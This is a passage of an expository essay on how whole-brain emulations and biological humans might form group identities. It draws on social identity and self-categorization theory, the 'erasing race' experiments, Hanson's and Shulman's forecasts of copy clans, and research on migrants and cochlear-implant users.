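Emulations might meet none of these conditions and still greatly harm biological humans. Brewer says that favouritism "is not benign" even when nobody feels antagonism. She cites studies in which people were less likely to help outsiders when it was unclear whether help was needed, gave them less benefit of the doubt, and saw them as less deserving of public welfare. Outsiders are worse off in these cases because people keep their sympathy and trust for their own group.

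How much this matters depends on what the person is in charge of. Imagine a city that normally uses 100 megawatts of electricity in winter. Data centres running emulations use 60, and 35,000 homes, all belonging to biological humans, use the other 40. Each home needs at least one kilowatt to keep its heating on, so the homes need at least 35 megawatts in total. During a hard frost, the city has only 90 megawatts.

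If the official in charge cuts everyone's power by 10%, the data centres get 54 megawatts and the homes get 36. The emulations run more slowly for a few days, and every home stays warm. Now suppose the official is an emulation and is a little more sympathetic to other emulations, whose situation she knows best. She cuts the data centres' power by only 5%. They get 57 megawatts, the homes get 33, and 2,000 homes lose their heating.

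She has moved three megawatts out of ninety. She has nothing against the people in those homes, and if asked to switch off the heating in 2,000 homes so that emulations could think 5% faster, she would probably have refused. But on her form she had to enter how much power the data centres should get. The experiments on rewards and penalties suggest that she would be fairer if she had to enter whose power to cut off. Weisel and Böhm similarly suggest that people might discriminate less if reminded that withholding help can have the same result as doing harm.

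If she then writes the 5% limit into the software that runs the grid, the same homes may go cold in every frost, even in years when a different, unbiased official is in charge.

The first officials to make such decisions would probably be biological humans, and the same bias would then work against emulations. If an official kept the homes at their usual 40 megawatts, the data centres would get 50, one sixth less than usual. The data centres could slow all the emulations down or pause one in six until the weather improved. An official who had never been paused might not think that pausing emulations deprives them of anything.

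## How a person comes to think as a member of one group and not another

The emulated official who cut the data centres' power by only 5% was thinking, at least for that moment, as an emulation. If she had thought of herself as a resident of the city, or as a public servant responsible for keeping everyone's heating on, she might have cut everyone's power equally. Social identity theory deals mostly with how people behave once they think as members of a group, and much less with why one membership comes to mind rather than another.

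According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, self-categorization theory grew out of social identity theory and tries to explain when people see themselves as members of a group and what determines which group. John Turner, Tajfel's former graduate student, developed it with his own students, and they presented it in full in the 1987 book *Rediscovering the Social Group*.

### Three levels of self

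Turner and his colleagues described three levels at which a person can think of herself: as an individual distinct from other individuals, as a member of a group distinct from other groups, and as a human being distinct from other species. The emulated nurse from Lisbon thinks of herself as an individual when her sister teases her about her singing, as a nurse when the nurses and doctors argue about who should work at Christmas, and as a human being when she watches a documentary about chimpanzees. Reicher and Hopkins, in *Perception, Action and the Social Dynamics of the Variable Self*, add that a person can think of herself even more broadly, as a living creature.

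Thinking of oneself at one level makes the other levels less prominent. When the nurse thinks of herself as a nurse, she pays less attention to what makes her unlike other nurses and to what she has in common with the doctors. Hogg, Abrams and colleagues (2004) go further in *The social identity perspective*, writing that only one identity is psychologically real in any given situation.

Turner's school treats every level of the self as equally real, though many people would say that the individual is the real self and the other levels are roles. On Turner's view, an emulation who says "we emulations" at a union meeting and "we humans" at a funeral is neither lying nor confused.

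The theory also holds that people can see two groups as different only by comparing them within some wider category. For example, people compare biologists with chemists as scientists. An emulation who complains that biological humans get better pay is comparing the two groups as workers, so she is assuming that they share a category, though that category need not be "human".

Once a group membership is salient, a person goes through what Turner called depersonalization, meaning that she sees herself as interchangeable with the other members of her group and so follows its norms. Cargile's *Self-Categorization Theory* gives the example of people at Black Lives Matter rallies who lay down in public places or confronted the police, which many of them might never have done otherwise. They did it because they saw themselves as part of a group whose members were doing it.

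### Accessibility and fit

Which category becomes salient depends on accessibility and fit. Accessibility is how ready a person is to use a category. Hogg and colleagues distinguish categories that are always accessible, because the person values them and uses them often, from categories that the immediate situation makes obvious. The nurse's profession is always accessible to her, while her being emulated would become accessible if she had just received an email about a fault in her data centre.

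Fit is how well a category matches what the person sees, and psychologists divide it into two parts. Comparative fit is high when the members of a category differ less from one another than from everyone else. Normative fit is high when the groups also differ in the way the person expects. *Personal and Social Identity*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of hairdressers who are sociable but not intellectual and chess players who are intellectual but not sociable. Both kinds of fit are high here, because the groups clearly differ and do so in line with the stereotypes. If the chess players had been the sociable ones, comparative fit would have been just as high but normative fit would have been low, and people would have been less likely to attribute the difference to group membership.

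Penelope Oakes, Turner and Alexander Haslam published experiments on fit in 1991. Oakes cites them as evidence for two predictions in a chapter of Brown and Gaertner's *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*. The first is that people see a gathering as two groups when the similarities and differences among its members follow the line between the groups and are consistent with what people believe about those groups. The second is that observers judge people as individuals when they vary more within the groups than between them.

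How observers make sense of what they see depends heavily on what they already believe. Oakes describes an experiment in which Douglas Medin and William Wattenmaker showed people two sets of children's drawings and asked them to explain what separated the sets. Participants who believed that mentally healthy children had drawn one set and disturbed children the other often pointed to the smiling faces as a sign of health. Those who believed that the difference was between creative and uncreative children pointed to the same smiling faces as a sign that the children lacked imagination. Similarly, an emulated nurse who stayed calm while a patient was dying might strike one colleague as a typical experienced nurse and another as a typical emulation.

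Hogg and colleagues describe the process as trial and error. A person tries an accessible category, checks how well it accounts for which people are alike and how they behave, and tries another if the fit is poor. She might try gender, then politics, then profession, and she stops when one fits well enough.

### The meta-contrast ratio

Turner gave comparative fit a formula, which he called the meta-contrast ratio:

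meta-contrast ratio = (average difference between the category's members and outsiders) ÷ (average difference among the category's members)

A ratio above 1 means members are more like one another than like outsiders. The higher the ratio, the better the category fits.

A hypothetical town council has three emulated members and three biological ones. On Monday it discusses religious policy, and each member's position is scored from 0, for keeping religion out of public life entirely, to 10, for giving it a large part. On Tuesday it discusses housing and public services, so the relevant score is for how each member lives, from 0, for a life wholly in a biological body, to 20, for a life entirely without one. The scores are invented.

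| | Emulations | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Religious policy (0 to 10) | 2, 8, 5 | 3, 7, 5 |
| Manner of living (0 to 20) | 7, 8, 7 | 3, 4, 3 |

On Monday, the emulation who scores 2 differs from the three biological humans by 1, 5 and 3. The one who scores 8 differs from them by 5, 1 and 3, and the one who scores 5 differs by 2, 2 and 0. The average of these nine differences is 22 ÷ 9, or 2.44. The emulations differ from one another by 6, 3 and 3, an average of 4. The ratio is 2.44 ÷ 4, or 0.61.

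"Emulation" is therefore a poor category on Monday, because the emulations disagree with one another more than they disagree with the biological humans. The emulation who scores 2 and the biological human who scores 3 form a much better category. They differ from each other by 1 and from the other four members by an average of 3.75, so their ratio is 3.75. An observer would see the debate as one between secularists and their opponents, with emulations on both sides.

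On Tuesday, the nine differences between the emulations and the biological humans add up to 36, an average of 4.0. The emulations differ from one another by 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. The ratio is 4.0 ÷ 0.67, or 6. Normative fit is also high, because everyone expects emulations to live differently from people with bodies. The six people divided over religion on Monday, but now they divide into three emulations and three biological humans.

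Only the subject changed between the two meetings. The council members' opinions and their attachment to emulations stayed the same. Changing the council's membership, for example by admitting artificial minds, would also alter the ratios.

### What happens when the comparison changes

Several experiments have found that how people describe themselves depends on whom they compare themselves with. In 1987 Michael Hogg and Turner put people in either groups of two men and two women or same-sex pairs. People in the mixed groups were more likely to describe themselves in terms of gender, presumably because gender distinguished some of the people in the room from others.

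The comparison can also change what people value. Reicher and Hopkins report studies by Sonnenberg in which psychology students valued money more when they compared themselves with divinity students and less when they compared themselves with economics students. Psychology students think of themselves as more materialistic than divinity students and less materialistic than economics students. An emulation's idea of what emulations care about could shift in the same way. When they compare themselves with biological humans, for example, emulations might pride themselves on how quickly they learn.

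People's views of other groups shift as well. Oakes, Haslam and Katherine Reynolds asked students at the Australian National University about students at a Catholic university, whom they generally saw as conservative and conventional. Some participants also expected to read about members of Call to Australia, an extremely conservative religious party. They described the typical Catholic student as more progressive than the others did, even when the researchers had told them nothing about any individual Catholic student.

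Haslam and Turner found in 1992 that whether people see someone as one of their own depends partly on who else is in the comparison. When the researchers widened the range of people being compared, participants' sense of what they shared with a given person changed as the meta-contrast ratio predicts. In 1995 Haslam and other colleagues reported that a wider comparison can also make a group's extreme members seem more typical of it.

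We can illustrate that last result by replacing the three emulations on the council with others who score 5, 7 and 9 on manner of living. Among themselves, the one who scores 7 is the most typical, because she is closest on average to the other two. When biological humans are present, we measure how typical each emulation is by dividing her average difference from the biological humans by her average difference from the other emulations. The one who scores 7 gets 3.67 ÷ 2, or 1.83, and the one who scores 9 gets 5.67 ÷ 3, or 1.89, which makes the one who scores 9 slightly more typical. If emulations spent much of their time comparing themselves with biological humans, they might come to see the least human-like among them as the best representatives of the group, and perhaps choose them as leaders.

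Changes like these can affect how people act. Reicher and Hopkins describe a study by Mark Levine and colleagues in which Manchester United fans saw someone fall over. When the researchers had led them to think of themselves as Manchester United fans, they helped a person in a United shirt. When the researchers had led them to think of themselves more broadly as football fans, they helped a person in the shirt of Liverpool, an old rival, as much as one in a United shirt, but they helped someone in a plain red shirt less.

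Most of these experiments are short, and many used students. They show that a small change in the comparison can change what people say and do in the next few minutes, but not that it can change whom they would stay loyal to over a lifetime.

### Criticisms of the theory

The ratio awkwardly favors small, tight categories. On the council's Tuesday, two of the emulations score exactly 7. The difference between them is zero, so their ratio as a pair is infinite, higher than the ratio of 6 for all three emulations. On Monday, the formula would group together the emulation and the biological human who both score 5, though they may never have spoken. The other parts of the theory can rule out such pairs. Nobody has a name for "people who score 7" or expects anything of them, so the category is neither accessible nor normatively meaningful. But the theory has no rule for weighing accessibility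 against fit, so a defender can always adjust the balance afterwards to get the right answer.

A related problem is the amount of calculation. There are 31 ways to divide six people into two groups, and more than half a million ways to divide twenty. *An Ingroup Critique of Self-Categorization Theory*, which comes from within the school, calls the ratio implausible as a basis for telling categories apart and suggests that the computation may be intractable. *Fodor's Self-Concept* makes the same objection more firmly. Hogg and colleagues' account suggests an answer, since people who try only a few familiar categories don't have to search through every possible division. This answer gives more weight to accessibility, and therefore to a person's habits and history.

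*Self-Categorization Theory 2.0* argues that seeing people as a unit and sorting them as equivalent are separate judgments, and that either can occur without the other. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and a porter, for example, do very different things but are plainly a team. An emulation might have the same sort of bond with the biological technician who looks after her hardware, and a formula that measured only their similarities would miss it.

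The theory's critics also complain that nobody can measure the perceived differences in advance. If our only evidence that people saw a large difference between emulations and biological humans is that they sorted one another that way, the explanation is circular. *Paying Attention to the Construct of Salience in Identity-Related Literature and Beyond*, a review of work on salience, found that social identity theory uses the term unclearly. Oakes's own position makes measurement harder, because she holds that the relevant features emerge during the comparison rather than existing as a fixed list beforehand.

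Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring first and predicting afterwards. In work on Scottish, British and European identity, a team first asked 45 people how similar the three categories seemed. The team used the answers to predict how a change in the comparison would affect other people's identification, then tested the prediction on 104 people. Participants identified less with Europe when the comparison included Germans and Americans, as predicted.

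The same study supports another criticism, that lasting attachments may matter more than the context. Participants' identification as Scottish and as British did not change. Hogg and colleagues allow for this, writing that a group's picture of itself can change dramatically when the group is small and new, but changes less in a group such as a large ethnic group, where long-standing ideas keep it stable. Self-categorization theorists can also count strong identification as a kind of accessibility, since people readily use the categories they care about. That keeps the theory consistent, but it means accepting that the situation has little influence on some identities.

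On this account, a newly woken emulation would have a stable sense of being Portuguese, but her idea of what emulations are like, and how much being one mattered to her, could change a great deal from week to week.

Another rival to fit may matter most for the first emulations. Shelley Taylor, Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 1978 that people notice a category when someone stands out, such as the only woman in a room of men. In *Still another look at the effects of fit and novelty*, Biernat and Vescio found that people judged a Black person more extremely when he or she was the only one in a group than when the group was balanced, as Taylor and Fiske would expect. They acknowledged that their memory results were quite consistent with Oakes's view and couldn't settle which side was right. The meta-contrast ratio can't be calculated for the only emulation on a hospital ward, because a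 category of one has no differences among its members to average, but her colleagues might still think of her as "the emulation."

### Whether an emulation would see herself as human

If the theory is even roughly right, whether emulations would see themselves as human depends on the situation, as does whether the nurse sees herself as Portuguese.

Biological people don't often think of themselves as human, because nearly everyone they talk to is human and the category rarely distinguishes one person from another. If an emulation described herself as a nurse, a mother and a Benfica supporter but didn't mention being human, her original would have done the same. The omission wouldn't show that she had stopped seeing herself as human. She might think about being human more often than her original did, because other people would keep bringing it up.

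Opinion polls of emulations would be hard to interpret, because the answers could depend on the questions that came before. If a pollster asked a thousand emulations whether they feel more human or more emulated after a page about server contracts and running speeds, many might answer "emulated", because they would have been comparing themselves with people who have neither. If the question came after a page about their parents and schools, more of them might answer "human". Both groups would be telling the truth, but a government that saw only the first poll might conclude that emulations had stopped thinking of themselves as human and write its laws accordingly.

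## Substrate, speed and copying as group boundaries

An emulated nurse would differ from her original in substrate and perhaps in speed, and there might be a million copies of her. A difference is more likely to divide people into groups if they can notice it, if it helps them predict who will side with whom, and if what happens to one person on one side tends to happen to the rest. It is also more likely to do so if the people on that side look like a single unit, a quality Donald Campbell named "entitativity" in 1958.

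In 2000 Brian Lickel and colleagues asked students to rate how much various collections of people seemed like real groups. Families and sports teams scored high, broad categories such as women scored lower, and people queuing at a bank scored near the bottom. The best predictor of a group's score was how much its members interacted. Emulations as a whole would be a broad category, and most of them would never meet.

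### Who sides with whom

For years psychologists thought that people couldn't help registering the race, sex and age of everyone they met. Researchers had tried many ways to stop people from sorting others by race, and none had worked. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, proposed that people pay attention to race because, in the societies they grew up in, it has been a clue to who is allied with whom. They reasoned that our ancestors travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone of another race, so they could not have evolved to look for it. But neighbouring bands did fight, and it helped to know who would take whose side.

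If that is right, people should pay less attention to race when something else is a better guide to alliances. The researchers showed students photographs of eight young men who supposedly belonged to two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each team had two Black and two white players, so race did not indicate which team a man was on. Each photograph appeared with a sentence from an argument between the teams, such as "you were the ones that started the fight". After 24 sentences and a minute's distraction, the students took a surprise test in which they had to match each sentence to the man who had said it.

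The students made many mistakes. The researchers wanted this because people tend to mix up speakers they have put in the same category. Suppose a student gets 14 sentences wrong. She credits 2 to the speaker's one teammate of his own race, 6 to his two teammates of the other race, 4 to the two opponents of his own race and 2 to the two opponents of the other race. The researchers would halve the last three numbers, because each covers two men, which leaves 2, 3, 2 and 1. That gives 5 mistakes within teams and 3 between teams, so she has been sorting the men by team. It also gives 4 mistakes within races and 4 between races, so she has not been sorting them by race.

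The students watched the argument for less than four minutes. The researchers then turned their scores into a measure of how strongly they sorted the men by team and by race, from 0 (not at all) to 1. When all the men wore the same colour and only their words showed whose side they were on, sorting by team scored 0.31 and sorting by race 0.67. When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. With photographs of different men, the same change reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not distinguishable from zero.

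The results were different for teams made up of men and women, where sorting by sex was 0.91 without team colours and 0.84 with them.

### How well the finding has held up

Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out a flaw in the paper, which other researchers had already cited more than a thousand times. Both versions of the experiment had teams that cut across race, and only the shirts differed, so the experiment could not show how teams affect sorting by race. The usual correction for the number of photographs had also turned out to bias the scores.

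He ran the missing comparison with 396 students. Some saw the same photographs of people in coloured shirts, but with angry sentences that had nothing to do with teams.

| What the students saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Angry sentences, no teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams, colours hidden during the memory test | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams, colours hidden during the memory test | 0.49 | 0.71 |
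| Basketball teams, colours visible during the memory test | about 0 | 0.62 |

Sorting by race fell much further than sorting by sex, as the original authors had predicted. The bottom row probably exaggerates the fall, because students who could see the shirt colours could match each team's sentences to its colour without remembering who said what.

Adding team colours also reduces categorisation by race less than it first seemed to. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the original design online with 463 Americans, following a plan they had published in advance. They found an effect size of 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. In *A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States*, Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020) pooled nine estimates and found an effect size of 0.137. The reduction is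 probably real but modest, at least when the only change is to make the teams easier to see.

Sorting by race can fall even when the teams aren't enemies. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, replaced the basketball players with volunteers from two charities who were chatting on a bus, all dressed in grey. When people belonged to no group, sorting by race was 0.74 for men and 0.50 for women. When they belonged to the charities, it fell to 0.40 for men and 0.08 for women. Sorting by sex hardly changed.

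### Whether substrate would work like a birthmark

The same paper describes an experiment that comes close to the case of emulations. Half the people in the photographs had a large wine-coloured birthmark on their faces. Participants did not sort people by the birthmark when told only that a common and otherwise harmless gene caused it, but sorted by it strongly when told that it marked who was allied with whom. Chaudhuri, Bobrow and Chatterjee (2026), in *Who Do We Remember?*, found something similar with burn scars. Their 497 participants saw scarred and unscarred faces paired with remarks about pets and hobbies, and barely sorted people by the scars, though the scars were easy to see.

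These results are consistent with Tajfel's. His boys favoured groups that meant even less than a birthmark, but they knew which group they were in, whereas nobody told the people looking at the birthmarks that they belonged to a side. People may not divide themselves by an obvious difference until somebody gives them a reason to.

Substrate is less obvious than a birthmark. Over the telephone an emulated nurse would sound like her original, and in a virtual meeting she and a biological colleague could look however they liked. A telephone company might label every call from an emulation. If emulations and biological humans worked together and quarrelled no more than anyone else, people might soon stop noticing the label. If the two groups were already on opposite sides of a dispute, the label would help people tell the sides apart, as the shirts did.

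Politics could create such sides without fighting. Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, found that people sorted speakers by the party they supported, even when the speakers neither cooperated nor quarrelled. When each party had both Black and white supporters, people sorted by race much less. So the town council's debate on religion, with emulations on both sides, would make substrate less noticeable. A debate on whether emulations should vote might do the opposite, if nearly all emulations were in favour and most biological humans against.

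Substrate might also turn out to be more like sex than like race. Kurzban and his colleagues think people attend to sex because evolution prepared them to. Our ancestors never met an emulation, so on that view substrate belongs with race. But the students had also spent their lives learning that sex predicts a great deal about people. If substrate came to predict as much, including whether someone eats, ages or can be in two places at once, people might keep sorting by it even when it had nothing to do with alliances. We can't tell from the basketball team experiments which explanation is right.

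They also measure only how an observer sorts strangers, not whom she would be loyal to. And alliances may not explain every kind of group. In *Societies and other kinds of social groups*, the biologist Mark Moffett (2022) objects that people also live in societies, usually with a territory, whose boundaries don't neatly follow who is aligned with whom. Two people from Lisbon may vote against each other all their lives and both still be Portuguese. Emulations could likewise become a society without being closely allied, for example if most of them lived under separate laws in one place.

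### Minds that run at different speeds

Emulations and biological humans would notice a difference in speed without anyone having to label it. Hanson expects the typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed. If a biological human spoke to such an emulation at 150 words a minute, each 0.4-second word would last nearly seven minutes for her, and a one-minute reply would last 16 hours and 40 minutes. If she called her biological sister every Sunday, she would live through about 19 years between calls.

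She could slow down for the call, since emulations could change speed by changing hardware. But in an hour at human speed she would miss nearly six weeks of her colleagues' lives. Some emulations would surely do this to talk to a sister, but few would do it to get to know a stranger, and friends who all run fast would have little reason to slow down together.

The same difficulty would divide emulations from one another. Hanson expects them to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times faster than the next. A reply that takes an emulation one minute to give would feel like eight minutes to a listener one step faster, and over an hour to a listener two steps faster. He expects cities to divide into districts by speed and speeds to become social classes, with faster emulations having higher status. Managers, for example, would run faster than many of the people they manage.

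Distance would also matter more. Hanson calculates that emulations at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Lisbon is about 11,000 kilometres from Osaka, and light takes 73 thousandths of a second to go there and back. If the emulated nurse and the emulated accountant both ran at that speed, each would experience a wait of at least 73 seconds for even an immediate reply, so they could write to each other but not chat.

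So speed does well on most of the tests. People notice it at once, it largely determines who can work together, and those who share a speed would spend their time with one another, which is what made Lickel's groups look like groups. It does worse as a boundary between emulations and biological humans, because an emulation who ran at human speed would find it easier to talk to her biological sister than to most other emulations.

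Some emulations might share a fate with biological humans. Hanson expects emulations who have grown too set in their ways to compete for work to retire to slow and therefore cheap hardware. He notes that these retirees, like biological humans, would live only as long as the civilisation of faster emulations around them remained stable. If it began to look unstable, both groups would have the same reason to worry and too little time to do much about it.

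Speed can be a group boundary only if computing is cheap enough. Faster emulations cost more to run, so the first ones might run no faster than a biological human. An emulation could also buy more speed, which makes speed more like wealth than like race.

### How large copy clans might become

Hanson forecasts that most emulations will descend from a small number of originals, but accounts of the forecast differ. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, he expects people to upload only a few hundred brains, perhaps as many as a thousand, and to make billions or even trillions of copies of each. In his own chapter summaries, Hanson writes more cautiously that most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, which leaves room for many smaller ones. Because he also expects all paid emulations to earn about the same, those clans would include most paid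 workers.

He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than families or identical twins do today. Clans would borrow money, bargain over pay and take part in politics as units, and large clans would discriminate against smaller ones. He thinks nepotism would be a worse problem in clans than it is in families, and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it.

Shulman explains why competition might make clans even more tightly knit. A clan whose members accept deletion gets more work out of the same hardware, because a fresh copy can do each short task. It can also test new teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the ones who learn best and delete the others. If it finds a good method, its members can keep it secret without relying on patent law, because they all want the same thing.

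Suppose a worker from such a clan earns $120 a day, and an emulation who refuses deletion earns $100. If hardware rents for $90 a day, both can pay their way, and people will make more copies of both. The new copies need hardware too, so the rent goes up. When it passes $100, the emulation who refuses deletion can't afford to exist. The clan can go on growing until the rent reaches $120. Nobody in the clan has to dislike her for this to happen. (Wages would fall as well, which would bring the same result sooner.)

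Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A government could ban superorganisms, but he doubts the ban would last. If the economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them could soon become powerful enough to impose its way of doing things on other countries, or those countries might copy it to keep up.

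The members might not see what they do as sacrifice. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. An emulation who agreed with the first group might regard deletion as losing an afternoon's memories. But Shulman points out that the question was only about surviving as a later self, not in a copy already running beside her, which is closer to what a clan would ask of its members.

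He also gives a reason why even a selfish emulation might want a loyal clan. If she cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people, she cares about both equally now. She would therefore like each to care about the other as much as about herself, and she might accept training that made them do so.

The reviewer in Reason doubts that short-lived copies would accept deletion quietly. Each would be a fully aware person, which he thinks "seems like a huge potential source of conflict", though he adds that a copy with only enough computing time for her task would have little chance to rebel. A clan whose members quarrelled over who should be deleted might be less united than an ordinary office.

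Both forecasts also assume that employers want emulated workers. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived. AI has already gone well beyond that, and nobody can yet emulate a mouse. Other AI may be doing most of the work by the time human minds can be emulated, in which case employers would not need a billion copies of one skilled worker. People might still copy themselves for company or to be in two places at once, but their clans would be closer to the size of families.

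### What twins and soldiers suggest about copies

Identical twins are the nearest thing we have to copies of people. In a 1999 study, Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had pairs of twins play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins, though they didn't always cooperate. This gives some support to the idea that copies would get on well.

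Copies would be far more alike than twins, who see even shared events from different points of view. Two copies made this morning would remember the same first day at school and have made the same promises. Each would also know how the other thinks. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each might cooperate because she expected the other to make the same choice, even if they had no loyalty to each other.

But copies would have quarrels that twins don't. Both would remember buying the same flat and marrying the same man, and both would be qualified for exactly the same jobs. Twins grow up knowing there are two of them, whereas a new copy would have to get used to it in a day. We can't learn from twin studies how people would cope with that.

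Research on identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group, points to another source of loyalty. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues measure fusion by asking people to choose among pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the group, that overlap to different degrees. People who feel completely fused are more likely to say they would fight or die for the group. Gómez and other colleagues found that identical twins felt more fused with each other than fraternal twins did.

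People can also fuse with non-relatives. After the Libyan uprising of 2011, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues asked fighters whether they felt closer to their families or to their battalions, and nearly half of those who had fought on the front line chose the battalion. The fighters were volunteers, so some may have been unusually devoted beforehand, but going through something terrible together probably brought them closer.

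Members of a copy clan would start with a lifetime of shared memories, good and bad, which might fuse them from the first day. After that, each copy would have new experiences with other people. A copy who had spent five years in a crisis ward with the same six nurses, some of them biological, might feel closer to them than to a copy of herself who worked in an accounts office.

### Clan or substrate

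Under Marilynn Brewer's 1991 theory of optimal distinctiveness, people want both to belong and to stand out, so they prefer groups that are neither very large nor very small. "Human" would be too broad for most purposes, and "emulation" might be too once there were billions of emulations, so a clan of copies looks like a better size.

Hanson's clans might have a billion members each and still stand out, because standing out depends mostly on a group's size relative to everyone else. If a trillion emulations were divided into a thousand equal clans, each clan would have a thousandth of the population. Portugal has a little over a thousandth of the world's population, and many people are very attached to being Portuguese.

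A clan's members might not see much of one another, however. Hanson suggests that emulations would avoid inviting two members of a clan to the same social event, because that complicates relationships, and that clans would bond better if their members didn't meet directly. He expects emulations to feel secure in their clans and to put more of their energy into identifying with their jobs and teams. The members of many teams would be created together, spend their free time together and end together. By Lickel's measure, such a team would look more like a real group than a clan would, and it would usually include people from several clans.

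Substrate could also become a group boundary. Clans would differ in wealth and character, but they would all stop running without power. A law barring emulations from owning property would apply equally to an emulation with a single copy and to a clan of a billion. People with nothing else in common can start to act together when others treat them all the same way, and clans used to acting as units could organise quickly.

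Which boundary mattered more might therefore depend on what a parliament was voting on that year. If the government proposed limiting how many copies anyone could make, the large clans would have the most to lose. Members of small clans, tired of losing jobs to the large ones, might vote for the limit alongside biological workers. If the government proposed letting the authorities switch off any data centre in an emergency without asking the people running in it, the poet and the accountants would probably vote the same way.

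## Whether nationality, religion and profession would outlast uploading

Votes about data centres would be rare, and on most days an emulation would have older loyalties to think about. She would wake with every group membership her original had. Suppose Beata, a Catholic nurse from Kraków, had her brain scanned at 45, and her emulation woke up less than a week ago. The emulation remembers speaking Polish all her life, going to Mass about two thousand times and working on hospital wards for twenty years.

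According to self-categorization theory, people readily use the categories they value and have used often, so Beata's old group memberships should come to mind long before the new one. They also mean more to her, since she cried at her daughter's first communion and nothing has yet happened to make her proud or ashamed of being an emulation.

A faithful emulation would keep the original's beliefs almost by definition. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival whether emulation could count as reviving someone. One replied that a faithful emulation of a person who was enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, stay enthusiastic. It would also keep the original's doubts. If the biological Beata believed that a machine cannot have a soul, the emulated Beata would wake up believing it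 too, and would have a religious reason to think she had no soul. People who believe this would probably not volunteer, so the first emulations might include a smaller share of devout Catholics than the population they came from.

### What happens to old memberships after a large change

Beata would wake up with her group memberships, but she might not keep them. Catherine Haslam, Jolanda Jetten and their colleagues argue, in their social identity model of identity change, that people adjust better to a big life change if they belonged to several groups beforehand and stay in them. *Multiple Social Identities Enhance Health Post-Retirement* applies the model to people who stop work. Haslam's team also surveyed 53 people recovering from strokes and found that those who kept their old groups were doing better, a result that *Social identity continuity and mental health among Syrian refugees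 in Turkey* also notes.

Niklas Steffens and colleagues followed 424 people in England for six years after they retired. Those who had belonged to two groups, such as a church and a sports club, had an estimated 2% risk of dying in that time if they kept both, 5% if they gave up one, and 12% if they gave up both. Illness may explain some of the difference, since people in failing health tend to drop out of groups.

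These studies measured how well people were doing, not how Catholic or English they felt. They are relevant to Beata mainly because they show how people lose memberships. A stroke survivor may remember every song her choir sang but no longer belong to it, because she can't get to rehearsals or because the others treat her differently. *Factors which Influence Risk Taking and the Evolution of Social-Identity*, a review of survivors' own accounts, reports that many struggle to achieve the social identity they want. Beata's memory would be intact, but she might lose her memberships in much the same way.

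An emulation who kept her old groups could still join a new one. *Connecting groups and behaviours* cites research on students starting university, which found that those who already belonged to more groups were more likely to identify as students. By that reasoning, an emulation who still had her parish and profession might find it easier to think of herself as an emulation too.

Migrants are a closer comparison to uploads than retirees are, because they enter a new society and can become attached to it without giving up the old one. Galli, Quinones Roa and colleagues used a long-running German survey to estimate how often immigrants move between four positions: attachment to both countries, only to Germany, only to the country of origin, or to neither. Immigrants mostly kept the same position, especially those attached to both countries or only to their country of origin, and positions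 became more fixed after 2015. Teenagers are less settled, and many minority teenagers in Germany change position within three years.

Even a small amount of movement each year can add up. Suppose that 95% of people keep the same attachment from one year to the next. After ten years about 60% would have kept it throughout, and after forty years about 13%. An emulation who ran at a thousand times human speed would live through those forty years in about two weeks. (The real decline would be slower, because some people hardly ever change, and they make up more and more of those who are left.)

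Migrants' neighbours also affect how much of their old identity they keep. Usually we can't tell whether Polish neighbours keep someone Polish or people who feel very Polish seek out Polish neighbours. But the foreign workers West Germany recruited in the 1960s and 1970s did not choose where they went. *Ethnic Spatial Dispersion and Immigrant Identity* found that those who ended up near more people from their own country kept more of their old identity and identified less with Germany. So Beata would probably stay more Polish if her employer ran her alongside other Polish emulations than if it ran her among emulations from forty countries who spoke English to one another.

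### When a device changes the trait that defines a group

Unlike migration, uploading changes a person's body. The closest existing case may be the cochlear implant, a device that turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. Many deaf people see themselves as a community with its own language and culture, and write "Deaf" with a capital D. An implant gives a deaf person some hearing, so it changes the trait that seems to make her part of the group. *Deaf Identity Under Pressure*, a study of Deaf people in Iceland, reports that one scholar considers implants incompatible with Deaf identity, but that other research has found the relationship to be more complicated.

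*Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants* describes an American study in which adolescents with implants were closer to hearing society and those without were closer to Deaf culture, yet 40% of both groups said they were both deaf and hearing. In the paper's own survey, close to 30% of parents and of teachers thought an implanted child had developed a deaf identity. Two thirds of the parents, but only a little over a third of the teachers, thought the child was comfortable being both deaf and hearing. Some teachers also noticed students moving towards a deaf or shared identity as they grew up, years after the operation.

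School also seems to influence identity. *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects*, a review of studies of people with implants, reports that deaf adolescents in mainstream schools identified less with Deaf culture, and that those who kept switching between types of school could not establish a cultural identity. Implant users rarely considered themselves culturally Deaf, even if they called themselves deaf. Some who did not sign felt they fully belonged in neither world. Sekoto and Hlayisi (2023), in *Identity construction among deaf adolescents and young adults*, list "unresolved" and "fluid" among the identities that young deaf people give themselves.

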